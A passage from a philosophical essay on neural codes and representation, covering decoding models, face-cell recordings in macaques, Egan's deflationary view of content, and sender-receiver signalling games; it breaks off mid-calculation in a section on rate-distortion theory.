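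Their example is a wire between a temperature gauge and a heater. In one design, the heater runs whenever current flows. In another, each pulse of current turns the heater on if it was off and off if it was on. In a third, only the precise timing of the pulses matters. An engineer who measured only the current couldn't tell which of these heaters the wire was connected to.

Researchers who record from V1 face a similar problem. A cell there may fire rapidly whenever an edge appears, but if its firing rate never affects any area that V1 sends signals to, the rate is not part of the brain's code. The brain could instead use the timing of the spikes or the pattern across many cells. de-Wit and colleagues add that a correlation between the cell's firing and a person's button presses doesn't show that the brain uses the firing rate, because the motor cortex probably isn't the area that receives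 V1's signals.

They conclude that there is no objective information, only information for a receiver. That goes too far, because the mutual information between a stimulus and a neural response depends only on how often each combination of the two occurs. The receiver does matter to whether the information makes any difference to the animal and, if content depends on use, to what the activity represents.

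Romain Brette had made a related complaint about a long dispute over whether the brain's code consists of firing rates or spike timing. In *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), he objects that this framing takes the viewpoint of an outside observer, who checks which of the two varies with the stimulus. Brette would ask which of them has a causal role in neural activity. Pohl and colleagues cite a 2019 article of his for the principle that researchers must assess use in causal terms.

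People who talk about neural codes can accept this demand. *Time Is of the Essence* counts a difference in neural activity as part of a code only if the rest of the nervous system uses it to achieve something. On that definition, the dispute is mainly about how often researchers have shown that neural activity qualifies as a code. But a causal role isn't enough to make a neural state represent something. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke can also change what an animal does, even though the damage doesn't represent anything.

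### What encoding and decoding models can show

According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a decoding model can show that a brain region contains particular information in a format the decoder can exploit. But it is usually a poor model of what the brain does, because it works backwards from brain activity to the stimulus, whereas the brain works forwards from that activity to a response. A decoder that predicted the person's response would at least work in the same direction as the brain.

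The output of elaborate decoders needs particular care to interpret. Some decoders use brain activity to produce a picture of what a person was looking at. Researchers can make these pictures more realistic by allowing only natural images as outputs, but the decoder will then produce a natural image whatever the activity contains, so some of the detail may come from the restriction and not from the brain.

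An encoding model predicts activity from the stimulus, the same direction in which the brain processes it, so the model can express a theory of how a region computes its response. It is also easier to prove wrong than a decoder that only has to choose between "cat" and "dog", because it has to predict the responses themselves. Kriegeskorte and Douglas still think that researchers can learn little from the success of a single model of either kind, and that they should test many models against one another. Even the best encoding model describes only how the activity arises. To learn what that activity represents to the brain, researchers must also find out what later areas do with it.

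The boundary between encoding and decoding depends on the region under study. For someone who studies V1, the processing between V1 and MT is part of the decoding, while for someone who studies MT it is part of the encoding. An account that derives content from a pair of mappings therefore has to apply to one stage at a time.

### Relating the activity to behaviour

One way to look for information the brain uses is to compare a classifier's performance with a person's. In 2007, Williams and colleagues scanned people as they tried to tell shapes apart. They could decode the shape's category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. In the early areas, they could decode it equally well whether or not the person answered correctly. In the later area, they could decode it only on trials with correct answers, which suggests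 that the answers depended on activity there.

A finer comparison uses the distance between a pattern of brain activity and the classifier's boundary. According to standard models of perceptual judgement, people decide faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. Carlson and Ritchie found that people also responded faster when their brain activity was further from the classifier's boundary.

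Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested where in the visual brain decodable information is linked to behaviour. According to Grootswagers's (2022) summary of his thesis, the study used fMRI and a "searchlight", which repeats one analysis at many small locations. The researchers first looked for places where a classifier could decode the category of what people saw. They then tested whether the same classifier could predict people's behaviour when they categorised things. They could decode category throughout the visual brain, but they could predict behaviour from only some of those locations. The link was strongest in the anterior ventral temporal cortex, towards the front of the underside of the temporal lobe.

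Testing whether a classifier fitted to a brain region also predicts behaviour gives better evidence of what the brain uses than decoding alone, because it can distinguish regions with similar decoding accuracy. But a region that fails this test may still contribute to behaviour. Later areas may need to transform an early area's activity before they use it, so a linear classifier fitted to the early area could fail to predict behaviour that depends on that area.

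Activity in a brain region can predict a person's behaviour even if the brain doesn't use that activity to produce the behaviour. For example, a blurred photograph may produce weaker patterns than a sharp one in many regions and also slow the person's response. Weaker patterns would then go with slower responses even in a region that played no part in the decision. Ritchie and colleagues mention a study in which V1 activity predicted whether people were seeing a visual illusion, but they don't think this shows that V1 represents the illusion. They suggest comparing the whole structure of the activity with a psychological model, instead of relying on decoding accuracy alone. In one study of this kind, Sha and colleagues collected people's judgements of how similar various animals and objects were. The brain activity that matched these judgements seemed to vary along a scale from less to more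 animate, rather than fall into two separate groups.

Researchers can rule out differences between pictures as an explanation by keeping the stimulus the same. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bradley and colleagues used a flat image of a transparent, turning cylinder. The cylinder seems to rotate first one way and then the other, although the image favours neither direction. Activity in the visual area MT predicted which direction the viewer would report. The stimulus couldn't explain this, but some unrecorded area might still have affected both MT and the report.

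### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort claims about representation into three levels, which need different evidence. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. Any decoder that works on held-out trials is enough to support such a claim, as long as the relation isn't spurious. V1 and MT both represent motion in this sense, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

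At Level 1, brain activity cannot misrepresent anything, just as the fuel gauge could not when covariation was the only requirement. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image entering the eye will at first reach to the wrong side of things, but their visual activity carries as much information about where things are as it did before. If an electric socket sets off a face area just as a face does, the activity carries the information that a face or a socket is present.

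At Level 2, a state must also be usable, which means that its information is relevant to the animal's goals and in a format that later stages could plausibly read. To show this, a researcher needs evidence about what the animal is trying to do and a decoder with suitable limits. Most studies with linear classifiers support claims at this level. If the task of the face area is to help identify other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. But this depends on which task the researcher assigns to the area, and Baker and colleagues accept that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about that choice. Level 2 leaves some of the same freedom as Egan's account, in which the theorist's purposes help determine content.

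At Level 3, the system must use the state, so a researcher has to show that changing the state changes what later parts of the system do. Errors at this level come from the state's effects, so when a hand closes on empty air, the researcher looks for an internal state whose effects were appropriate to a solid object within reach. The person in the flipping glasses may be different, because their visual activity may contain good information about the object that the rest of the system misuses.

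Baker and colleagues don't regard Level 3 as better than the others. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound may gain nothing from it until they learn the language, but a researcher who studies learning may want to say that they had a useful representation all along. Problems arise when researchers use evidence from one level to support a conclusion about another. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which they published. Some published at a lower level than they thought, but nobody published at a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that the visitors were cautious in what they published, and that some researchers think of representations as states that the brain uses while their experiments show only that it could use them.

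### Changing the activity

The most direct way to find the brain's own decoder is to change the activity and see what happens. Suppose a field of dots drifts x degrees to the right of straight up, where x is between −10 and 10. One neuron responds by firing 10 + x times a second, and another by firing 10 − x times a second. A researcher can recover x by subtracting the second rate from the first and halving the result, or by just subtracting 10 from the first rate. Both decoders are right on every trial, so recordings can't show which is closer to what the brain does.

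Now an electrode changes the rates while the dots stay the same. The two decoders predict different reports from the animal.

| Change in firing rates | If the brain uses half the difference | If the brain uses only the first neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Second neuron up by 4 | Report moves 2 degrees left | No change |
| Both neurons up by 4 | No change | Report moves 4 degrees right |

Such an experiment can also produce a clear case of misrepresentation. If the dots drift straight up but the extra spikes in the second neuron make the animal report a drift of 2 degrees to the left, the activity has the effect it normally has when the dots drift that way.

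Experiments of this kind on MT go back several decades. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues stimulated monkeys' MT neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Chemical damage to MT made monkeys worse at perceiving motion, and magnetic pulses over the corresponding area did the same in people. These results are much stronger evidence that the brain uses activity in MT to judge motion than any difference in classifier accuracy, and they support the opposite conclusion from the accuracies of 86 and 65 per cent.

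If the animal reports upward motion by looking up, the electrode might shift its reports just by pushing its eyes upwards. The researcher can test this by training the animal to report upward motion by looking left. If the stimulation affects the judgement of motion, the animal should now look left more often, but if it only drives the eyes, they should still go up.

Electrodes and magnetic pulses usually affect many cells at once, so two decoders as similar as those in the table are hard to test in a living brain. They are much easier to test in an artificial network, where a researcher can set each unit separately. The result also depends on everything between the stimulated cells and the report. If the report moves 4 degrees where the first decoder predicts 2, the next area may be using a different rule, or a later area may be doubling the value. To find out which, the researcher has to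 both record from those areas and stimulate them.

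## Face cells in the macaque: does content explain anything?

Most decoders in brain imaging choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Researchers have decoded much more from recordings of single cells, including a recognisable picture of the face an animal was looking at. Heemskerk uses one such study to argue that what brain cells represent helps explain what they do. Egan's view implies that saying what they represent is only a helpful way of describing them.

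The cells are in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects. It contains several face patches, small areas where many cells respond more to faces than to anything else. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, recorded from 205 cells in two monkeys, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch (AM). AM is further forward and seems to be the last stage of face processing in this region.

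### Faces as lists of numbers

To describe faces mathematically, Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 people. The positions of the landmarks gave the shape of each face. A program then warped each photograph until its landmarks were in the average positions. The remaining differences, such as hair colour, made up the face's appearance.

They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most from one face to another. They kept 25 combinations for shape and 25 for appearance, so a list of 50 numbers described how each face differed from the average face. Most of the numbers affect several parts of the face. The first shape number, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. The procedure also works in reverse, turning any list of 50 numbers into a realistic face. Chang and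 Tsao generated 2,000 new faces this way and showed each to the monkeys several times, for 150 milliseconds at a time.

A simple equation approximately describes how a cell responded:

r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the cell's firing rate, f is the list of 50 numbers for the face, and c₀ is a constant. The list c gives a weight to each of the 50 numbers and defines the cell's axis, a direction in the space of faces. The dot product c · f multiplies each number in f by its weight and adds the results. To estimate the axis, Chang and Tsao averaged all the faces, counting each one in proportion to the spikes it produced. On average a cell responded significantly to 6.1 of the 50 numbers, although some responded to none and others to as many as 17. Most cells in the middle patches were more sensitive to shape, and most in AM to appearance.

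### Different faces, same firing rate

An example with three features shows what such a cell can and can't distinguish. Let w be the width of a face, s the distance between the eyes and b the brightness of the skin, each measured from the average face. Cell 1 has the axis (2, 1, −1) and fires 20 times a second for the average face, so its rate is 20 + 2w + s − b. The table shows how cell 1 and two cells with other axes respond to three faces.

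| Face | w | s | b | Cell 1: 20 + 2w + s − b | Cell 2: 20 + w + b | Cell 3: 20 + s + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | −1 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| T | 4 | −2 | 0 | 26 | 24 | 18 |

Cell 1 fires 26 times a second for faces P, Q and T. Q is narrower than P, which lowers the rate by 4, but its wider-set eyes and darker skin each raise it by 2. All the faces that produce this rate lie on a plane at right angles to the cell's axis. Each of cell 2's firing rates also has its own plane. For face P, the planes for cells 1 and 2 cross in a line that contains T but not Q. Cell 3's plane crosses that line only at P. Algebraically, the three rates give three equations whose only solution is w = 3, s = 1 and b = 1.

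To recover 50 features, a decoder needs at least 50 cells with suitably different axes, and more in practice because firing rates are noisy. A single cell's rate can at most represent something like "2w + s − b is 6", which is true of many faces, so only a group of cells can represent one particular face.

Chang and Tsao tested this directly. While recording from a cell, they calculated its axis and generated faces that differed either along the axis or at right angles to it. In 22 cells, changes at right angles had on average 8.5 per cent as much effect as changes along the axis. The pattern held even for cells that respond to very few faces and that earlier researchers had taken to be detectors of particular individuals. Such a cell may respond to several faces that look nothing alike, because they all lie far along its axis.

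In a rival model, each cell fires most for one particular face, and less the more another face differs from it. This model explained about 42 per cent of the variation in the cells' responses to new faces, while the axis model explained 57 per cent. Because of noise, even a perfect model could have explained only about 72 per cent.

Chang and Tsao fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 faces and used it to reconstruct the remaining one, repeating this for every face. Given a reconstruction, a program picked the original out of 40 faces about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. People choosing between the original and one other random face were right 88 per cent of the time.

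In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. They point out that others had already proposed that groups of cells carry this information together, and they call the idea of one cell for each face a straw man. Their complaint about the conclusion's novelty is fair. But the model with favourite faces doesn't need one cell for each person, so comparing the two models is still informative.

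### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

Chang and Tsao counted all the spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, which gives each cell a single axis. Later work from Tsao's laboratory shows that the axis can change during this period.

In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) compared monkeys' responses to unfamiliar faces and faces they knew well. In AM, a cell's axis was at first similar for both kinds of face, but the two axes began to diverge after about 105 milliseconds. A decoder fitted to late responses to unfamiliar faces did badly on familiar ones. The researchers conclude that the brain would need a different decoder for familiar faces at this stage.

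Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found a larger change that affects faces in general. For about the first 100 milliseconds, face cells use much the same axis for faces as for other objects, which is good for detecting faces. The axis for faces then reverses along its main directions, and the cells become sensitive to finer differences between individuals. The switch takes less than 20 milliseconds and doesn't happen for other objects. In a middle patch, the axis clearly reversed in 62 per cent of cells. A decoder fitted to early responses and applied to late ones, or vice versa, failed completely to reconstruct the faces.

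Suppose cell 1's axis reverses to (−2, −1, 1). Face P, which produced 26 spikes a second early on, now produces only 14. Under the old decoding, 14 would mean that 2w + s − b is −6, a face on the opposite side of the average. So a firing rate has no fixed content on its own. We can restore a single mapping by treating time as part of the vehicle, so that "26 early" and "14 late" both stand for a value of 6. A downstream brain area could use this mapping only if it could distinguish early spikes from late ones. Shi and colleagues found that a decoder fitted to early and late responses together worked reasonably well, so one decoder may be enough, as long as it has access to the timing.

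### Egan's case that content is a gloss

As Heemskerk reconstructs it, Egan's argument begins with what she calls the theory proper, the part of a scientific theory that is enough to explain an ability such as recognising faces. Its three components are the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the ecological component, which covers how internal states normally vary with things in the environment. Content explains something only if it also belongs in the theory proper.

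Egan thinks content would have to meet two requirements to belong there. It would have to be essential, meaning that scientists use it to decide which states count as the same kind. It would also have to be naturalistic, meaning that some relation between the state and the world determines the content independently of the scientist's interests.

She denies that content is essential, because scientists classify states by their mathematical function. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, certain cells compute a function that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. They would compute the same function in surroundings where those changes came from something other than edges. The content would be different, but the mechanism would work the same way.

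She also denies that any suitable relation picks out one content. Activity in a human face area correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On her view, a scientist says that the activity represents faces because this description shows readers which ability the research is about, so the description is a gloss on the theory and not part of the explanation.

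Egan's precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* still treats content as something a state could have lacked. Her view allows a scientist to say that a face cell represents the width of a face, provided its firing varies with width, but the explanation comes from that variation rather than from the content.

### Whether shape cells and appearance cells compute the same function

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's requirements and argues that the face cells meet them. He says that cells that respond to shape and cells that respond to appearance compute the same function, because both take a dot product. Chang and Tsao write that the fundamental difference between the patches lies in the axes, "not in the coding scheme". The cells' location can't separate the two types either, since each area contains some of both. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers classify the cells by their content.

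Cells with different axes compute different functions. Cell 1 computes 2w + s − b and cell 2 computes w + b, which give different answers for most faces. We could describe both cells as taking a dot product, just as we could describe a machine that triples numbers and one that multiplies them by five as both multiplying, but the two machines still compute different functions. A cell's axis stays the same from face to face, so it is part of the function the cell computes, not an input to it.

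Heemskerk anticipates this reply. He grants that a finer description of the function might include the axis, but points out that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in it. Researchers find them by observing how the cell responds to features of faces. That doesn't show that the numbers involve content. We have to find a spring's stiffness by hanging weights on it and measuring how far it stretches, but the spring doesn't represent the weights.

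A different example supports his argument better. Suppose one cell's rate is 20 + 2w + s and another's is 20 + 2b + h, where h is the darkness of the hair. Both cells compute the same function from two numbers to a firing rate, but the numbers measure different things, and nobody could explain how a monkey recognises faces without mentioning that difference. So the mathematical function can't be the whole explanation.

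Egan doesn't claim that it is, because the ecological component already includes the fact that one cell's rate varies with width and the other's with brightness. Heemskerk needs to show that the study uses content for something beyond these variations. The obvious candidate is misrepresentation, because a state that merely varies with a feature can't be false. But Chang and Tsao never need to call a cell's response false. If their model predicts 26 spikes a second and the cell fires 23 times, the difference counts as noise or a weakness in the model.

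Heemskerk uses a thought experiment to argue that a change of content would make a difference to the system. Suppose all faces become as flat as a mannequin's, but each emits its own sound, and the cells that used to carry information about shape now carry information about sound. If the monkey can no longer recognise faces, the change has affected what it can do. If it still can, it must do so in a different way, and scientists would need a new theory of how the cells encode and decode.

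Heemskerk's second possibility is less convincing than the first. If new connections from the ears drove the cells to exactly the rates that each person's face used to produce, everything downstream of them would go on as before. The connections into the cells would have changed, and so would what the cells vary with, but Egan's theory proper covers both. Scientists would indeed have to revise their theory, but they could do so without mentioning content.

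### What decoding can settle

Heemskerk's answer to Egan's other requirement is more promising. He limits a state's content to what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times when it sees blue, but the cells it connects to treat any rate above 50 as 50. A researcher with an electrode could use the neuron to tell green from blue, but the rest of the animal's brain could not, so on Heemskerk's account the neuron doesn't represent the difference between the colours.

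This restriction doesn't depend on what a researcher finds interesting, and it rules out many things that merely accompany a state. Hands often appear where faces do, but they aren't the content of a face cell if later cells can't recover anything about hands from it. Egan's ecological component, by contrast, includes every such regularity. Decoding can therefore show how finely a system distinguishes its states, which is an objective fact about the system.

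It is less clear that decoding determines what the distinctions are about. The monkeys in the study looked at pictures on a screen. A later cell receives the same spikes whether a real face, a photograph or a good mask caused them, so it can't decode the difference. Chang and Tsao also showed some side views and found that cells in AM tended to respond to corresponding appearance features in front and side views. This suggests the cells track something more stable than a particular pattern of light on the eye, but photographs have stable features too.

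Heemskerk asks that content be as precise as any other term scientists can test, not that it be perfectly determinate, and he thinks technical definitions provide this precision. Chang and Tsao define "shape" by landmarks and principal components but give no such definition of "face", so Heemskerk holds that the cells represent shape and that calling them representations of faces is a gloss. He argues that any remaining indeterminacy is harmless if the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena. But a monkey and a photograph of a monkey are different phenomena, and the difference matters especially to another monkey. Whether a cell's response to a photograph is an error also depends on whether its content concerns a real animal or only a visible shape.

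The technical terms partly reflect the researchers' choices, though the data limit these. When Chang and Tsao replaced their features with components of the original images, without first aligning the landmarks, the axis model explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in responses. But Shi and colleagues describe face cells with 60 features from AlexNet, an artificial neural network trained to classify images. These features aren't divided into shape and appearance. The cells still have different axes in this description, but the two types on which Heemskerk bases his argument are no longer built into it. He could reply that both descriptions capture the same content in different terms, as litres and gallons do for petrol. To support that reply, he would have to show that the two descriptions match on which differences between faces the rest of the brain can use.

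### Feasible decoding and actual decoding

The decoding constraint concerns the system's own decoder, but Chang and Tsao fitted a decoder for the experimenters' use. Heemskerk accepts that the study focuses on what researchers could decode. He thinks it shows that the brain could feasibly use the same linear method, but concedes that the claim that it does "requires further testing".

Chang and Tsao recorded the cells one after another, so their decoder combined spikes that had never occurred together. As they note, a brain using a similar method would have to work with cells firing at the same time. If those cells share some of their noise, a decoder fitted to separate recordings may not be the best one for the brain to use. The monkeys also weren't trying to recognise anyone. They sat with their heads held still and received juice for keeping their eyes on a small spot, so Chang and Tsao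 couldn't link the activity to a decision about a face.

Chang and Tsao also ran simulations to show the advantages of a code based on axes. A simple artificial network had to identify one of 200 faces from only ten input units. If the faces varied along more than three dimensions, the network did better when each unit measured a position along an axis than when each measured the distance from a particular face. The axis units also coped better with heavy noise. These results suggest why evolution might favour such a code, but they don't show that later brain areas read it as the network did. The study is good evidence that the information is usable, in Baker and colleagues' terms, but it isn't good evidence that the monkey uses it.

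Other work provides some evidence that the brain uses the activity in face patches. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating these patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects. The activity therefore very likely affects what an animal sees, although many different decoders could produce such a distortion.

As with the drifting dots, a more precise experiment would change the cells' rates in a pattern that the linear decoder maps to one particular change in the stimulus. In the three-cell example, making P one unit wider raises cell 1's rate by 2 and cell 2's by 1, and leaves cell 3's unchanged. If the brain decodes these cells linearly, an electrode that produced the same changes should make a monkey mistake P for a wider face. Now suppose all three axes have reversed by the time the current arrives. The same changes should then make the face seem narrower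 if the brain has switched to a new decoder, but wider if it still uses the old one. Electrodes are still too imprecise for this test.

### Whether neuroscientists observe representations

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations. They think the dispute starts from a false premise, since philosophers usually treat representations as things a theory posits to explain behaviour and then argue about whether the theory needs them. They compare this to an old disagreement about whether nerve fibres form a continuous network or consist of separate cells. Better stains and microscopes settled that question, and scientists now regard neurons as observable.

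One account gives three criteria for a sensory representation. A signal must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond to similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide its behaviour. Face cells clearly meet the first two, since a small change in a face along a cell's axis produces a small change in the cell's firing rate. Chang and Tsao's recordings can't establish the third, though the stimulation experiments provide some evidence for it.

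Face cells could meet all three criteria without anyone having observed their content. For Thomson and Piccinini, a signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal makes that more probable. When cell 1 fires 26 times a second, it becomes more probable that the face is wide, that its eyes are far apart and that there is an animal nearby. Their definition selects one of these as the content by also requiring that the system have the function of producing the signal so that it carries that information and can guide behaviour towards the thing in question. This makes error possible, because a signal can occur when the thing it has the function of tracking is absent. Researchers can't record a function with an electrode, so they have to infer it, usually from what the system does for the animal.

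Thomson and Piccinini therefore have a strong reply to anyone who doubts that the brain contains signals that stand in for things and guide behaviour. Egan doesn't doubt this, and her theory proper includes how these signals vary with the environment and affect behaviour.

The change in the face code may offer a better argument against Egan. Face P makes cell 1 fire 26 times a second early in the response and 14 times a second later. Suppose future experiments find that the two states have the same effect on what a monkey does, such as approaching a particular companion. The firing rates differ, so they wouldn't explain this, but it would help to know that both states represent the same value on the cell's axis. Egan could reply that this value is the output of a mathematical function and that the mechanism treats the two states alike, so she needs no content to explain the result. But she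 would then be using an encoding and a decoding to explain what the animal does, and would disagree with Heemskerk mainly about whether the value the two states share counts as content.

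## A sender and a receiver that settle on a code

Face cells already use a code, which researchers have to work out from recordings. But codes also arise where nobody has chosen one. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis built a simple model that helps explain how. In one of his examples, from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, so that Paul Revere could prepare the right defence. In this set-up, the sender can see the world but can only make signs, while the receiver can act but sees only the signs (Godfrey-Smith, 2012, *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*).

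### The smallest game

The smallest version of the model has two states (land and sea), two signals (one lantern and two) and two acts (guarding the road and guarding the shore). Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the sender and receiver each get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. The sender's rule maps states to signals, and the receiver's rule maps signals to acts. Each has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs of rules.

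| Sender's rule | Receiver's rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Land → one, sea → two | One → road, two → shore | 1 |
| Land → two, sea → one | One → shore, two → road | 1 |
| Land → one, sea → two | One → shore, two → road | 0 |
| Always one | Always road | ½ |

The first two rows are the perfect codes. The pair in the third row always produces the wrong act, as does one other pair. In the last row, the lantern carries no information and the receiver ignores it. This pair and eleven others average ½.

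In each perfect code, either party would do worse by changing its rule while the other kept its own. No other pair of rules has this property. The pair in the last row is stable in a weaker sense, because neither party would gain by changing alone. If the sexton started to hang the lanterns informatively, Revere would still ignore them, and if Revere started to watch the lanterns, he would still learn nothing from them.

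The sender's rule is an encoding function and the receiver's rule is a decoding function. In a perfect code, the two together take each state to the act that suits it, so the agreement condition holds exactly. The two lantern codes are different arrangements, unlike "high means 1" and "high means 0", which are two readings of the same logic gate. We can find out which code is in place by hanging one lantern and seeing where the guards go. This is possible partly because the model's author has already decided what the states are and which acts suit them.

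### How a code becomes established

Lewis assumed that sender and receiver were rational and knew a good deal about each other. According to *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020), these assumptions made his model seem unimportant to philosophers who wanted to explain meaning without taking thoughts for granted. In 1996, Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection could replace rational choice in the model. Trial-and-error learning can also replace it.

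Suppose the sender keeps a box of tickets for each state, and the receiver keeps a box for each signal. Every box starts with one ticket for each option. Each player draws a ticket at random from the relevant box, follows it and puts it back. If the act suits the state, both players add another ticket like the one they drew. On the first night, the British come by land. The sender happens to draw "one lantern" and the receiver draws "road", which suits the state, so both add a matching ticket.

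The next time the British come by land, the chance of a suitable act is 11 in 18, up from 1 in 2. If they come by sea, it falls to 5 in 12, because the guards now tend to go to the road when they see one lantern. Two lanterns still succeed half the time when the British come by sea, but one lantern succeeds only a third of the time, so the sender is likely to earn more tickets for using two, although nobody has yet rewarded that choice. Averaged over both states, the chance of success has risen only from 50 to about 51 per cent, but later successes build on the first. If the sender had drawn "two lanterns" on that first night, the same process would have favoured the other code.

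A code can spread by natural selection without any individual learning it. If individuals inherit their rules and leave more offspring when their payoffs are higher, those using the more common of two rival codes will get higher payoffs, and that code will spread. When one state is much more likely than the other, however, a population often ends up with signals that carry no information. If the British come by land nine times in ten, someone who always guards the road is right nine times in ten. A newcomer who follows the lanterns will do worse than that if many neighbours hang two lanterns whatever they see.

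Even after the sender and receiver settle on a code, a signal could be either a statement or a command. A single lantern could mean "they are coming by land" or "guard the road". Lewis suggested that this depends on who has more discretion. If the receiver can choose among several responses and the sender has to follow a fixed rule, the signal is a statement, and in the opposite case it is a command. In the smallest game neither has any discretion, so Lewis's suggestion doesn't decide between the two.

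### Signals that can be false

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is the list of each state's probability given the signal. In a perfect code, land is certain given one lantern, so the list is (1, 0). The lantern has the same informational content in the third row of the table, even though the guards there always go to the wrong place. As with covariation in the fuel gauge, informational content can't be false.

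Functional content depends on what keeps the signal in use. A signal has it only if selection or learning maintains the two rules, and only if the receiver responds differently to some other signal. To find this content, Shea and colleagues first work out a baseline, the average payoff when the receiver chooses the best single act and ignores all signals. They then look for the states in which responding to the signal does better than that. If both parties get the same payoffs, the weight of state Sᵢ in the content of signal M is

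P(Sᵢ | M) × (v(Sᵢ) − b) / s

where v(Sᵢ) is what the response to M earns in that state, b is the baseline, and s makes the weights add up to 1. States where the response doesn't beat the baseline get a weight of zero. If the payoffs differ, both parties have to beat their own baselines, and the smaller gain counts.

In the lantern game, the baseline is ½. Guarding the road after seeing one lantern earns 1 when the British come by land, so land gets all the weight and the two kinds of content match.

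They differ when the sender has a reason to mislead. In a game that Shea and colleagues adapt from work on animal signals, males are of high or low quality. Mating is worth 2 to any male, but to a female it is worth 2 if the male's quality is high and 0 if it is low. Not mating is worth 1 to each, so every male gains by mating, but a female gains only from a high-quality mate. A male can give a signal that reduces his payoff by ¼ if his quality is high and by ½ if it is low.

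Suppose three of twelve males are of high quality. All three signal, and so do three of the nine low-quality males. Females accept half of those who signal and none of the rest. No individual can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A low-quality male gains ½ on average by signalling, which equals the cost. Since half the signallers are of low quality, the signal rules out neither state and its informational content is (½, ½). But a female's response gets her more than her baseline of 1 only if the male is of high quality, so the functional content is "high quality". This content is false when a low-quality male signals. If the female then mates with him, he benefits at her expense, which Shea and colleagues call deception.

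This helps with the problem, raised by the stuck fuel gauge, of how to choose the occasions that determine a state's content. A signal's content is determined by the occasions on which responding to it worked better than ignoring it. False signals can even be as common as true ones, as they are among these males.

But the baseline creates some odd results. Another of their games has three equally likely states but only two signals, so the sender has to use the first signal for both S1 and S2. The response to it earns 7 in S1 and 4 in S2, and the baseline is 4. Because the payoff in S2 doesn't exceed the baseline, the functional content is just S1. By this definition the signal is false whenever the sender uses it in S2, although Shea and colleagues describe the mating game as the first of their cases with false content. If the payoff in S2 were 4.1, the content would become "S1 or S2" and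 the same signal would be true. A change that small shouldn't turn an error into a correct signal. The weights themselves change much less, from (1, 0) to about (0.97, 0.03), so the problem is in turning them into a sentence that has to be true or false.

The definition also assigns no content to some working signals. In certain games with costly signals, sender and receiver can settle into a stable exchange that leaves both worse off than if nobody signalled. The signals carry information and the receiver acts on them, but the payoffs don't exceed the baseline in any state. Shea and colleagues suggest that a more local comparison might solve this, but they don't work one out.

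Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, allows for error in another way, by defining a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. In the mating game, only high-quality males would presumably signal at that arrangement, so a low-quality male's signal is again false. Birch's account can also give signals content before a code has settled, which Shea and colleagues rule out. With the boxes of tickets, one lantern might mean "land" after the first success. Before that success, neither code is nearer than the other, so it's hard to see what the lantern could mean.

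Planer and Godfrey-Smith see no need to choose one relation between signal and world as the meaning. They think that once we know what the sender and receiver do and why they keep doing it, nothing is left to explain, and that different relations matter in different contexts. That is reasonable for many purposes, but anyone who calls a signal false has to say which of its contents is false, because the low-quality male's signal does fit its informational content.

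### Sending as little as possible

The sexton and Revere are separate people with their own interests, but senders and receivers inside an animal are harder to identify. Planer and Godfrey-Smith compare hormones to ordinary signals, because one part of the body releases them and another responds. Neurons fit this model less well, because they also transform activity and create new patterns as they pass it on. Also, not everything downstream of a neuron is a receiver.

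In *The information-processing perspective on representation*, Martínez (2025) suggests looking for signs that a system has adapted to transmit information efficiently. He uses Shannon's model of communication, with an encoder between the source and the channel and a decoder between the channel and the destination. The decoder's output may be a copy of the message or an act. For Martínez, representations are signals whose function is to transmit information, and they have to balance three demands.

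The first quantity to minimize is rate, the average number of bits the encoder uses per message. The second is distortion, which measures how badly the output suits the message. A payoff table measures the same thing, except that higher numbers are better. The third is the computational complexity of the encoder and decoder.

Shannon's theory gives an exact limit for the first two. Suppose the source is a series of fair coin tosses and the destination has to produce a copy. Each wrong toss counts as one error, and we can tolerate errors in 10 per cent of the copy. The least possible rate is

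R(0.1) = 1 − H(0.1), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Each toss starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A copy that is wrong one time in ten leaves H(0.1) = 0.332 + 0.137, or about 0.47 bits, so the signal has to remove the rest, a rate of about 0.53 bits per toss. For 1,000 tosses, the encoder therefore needs at least 531 bits.

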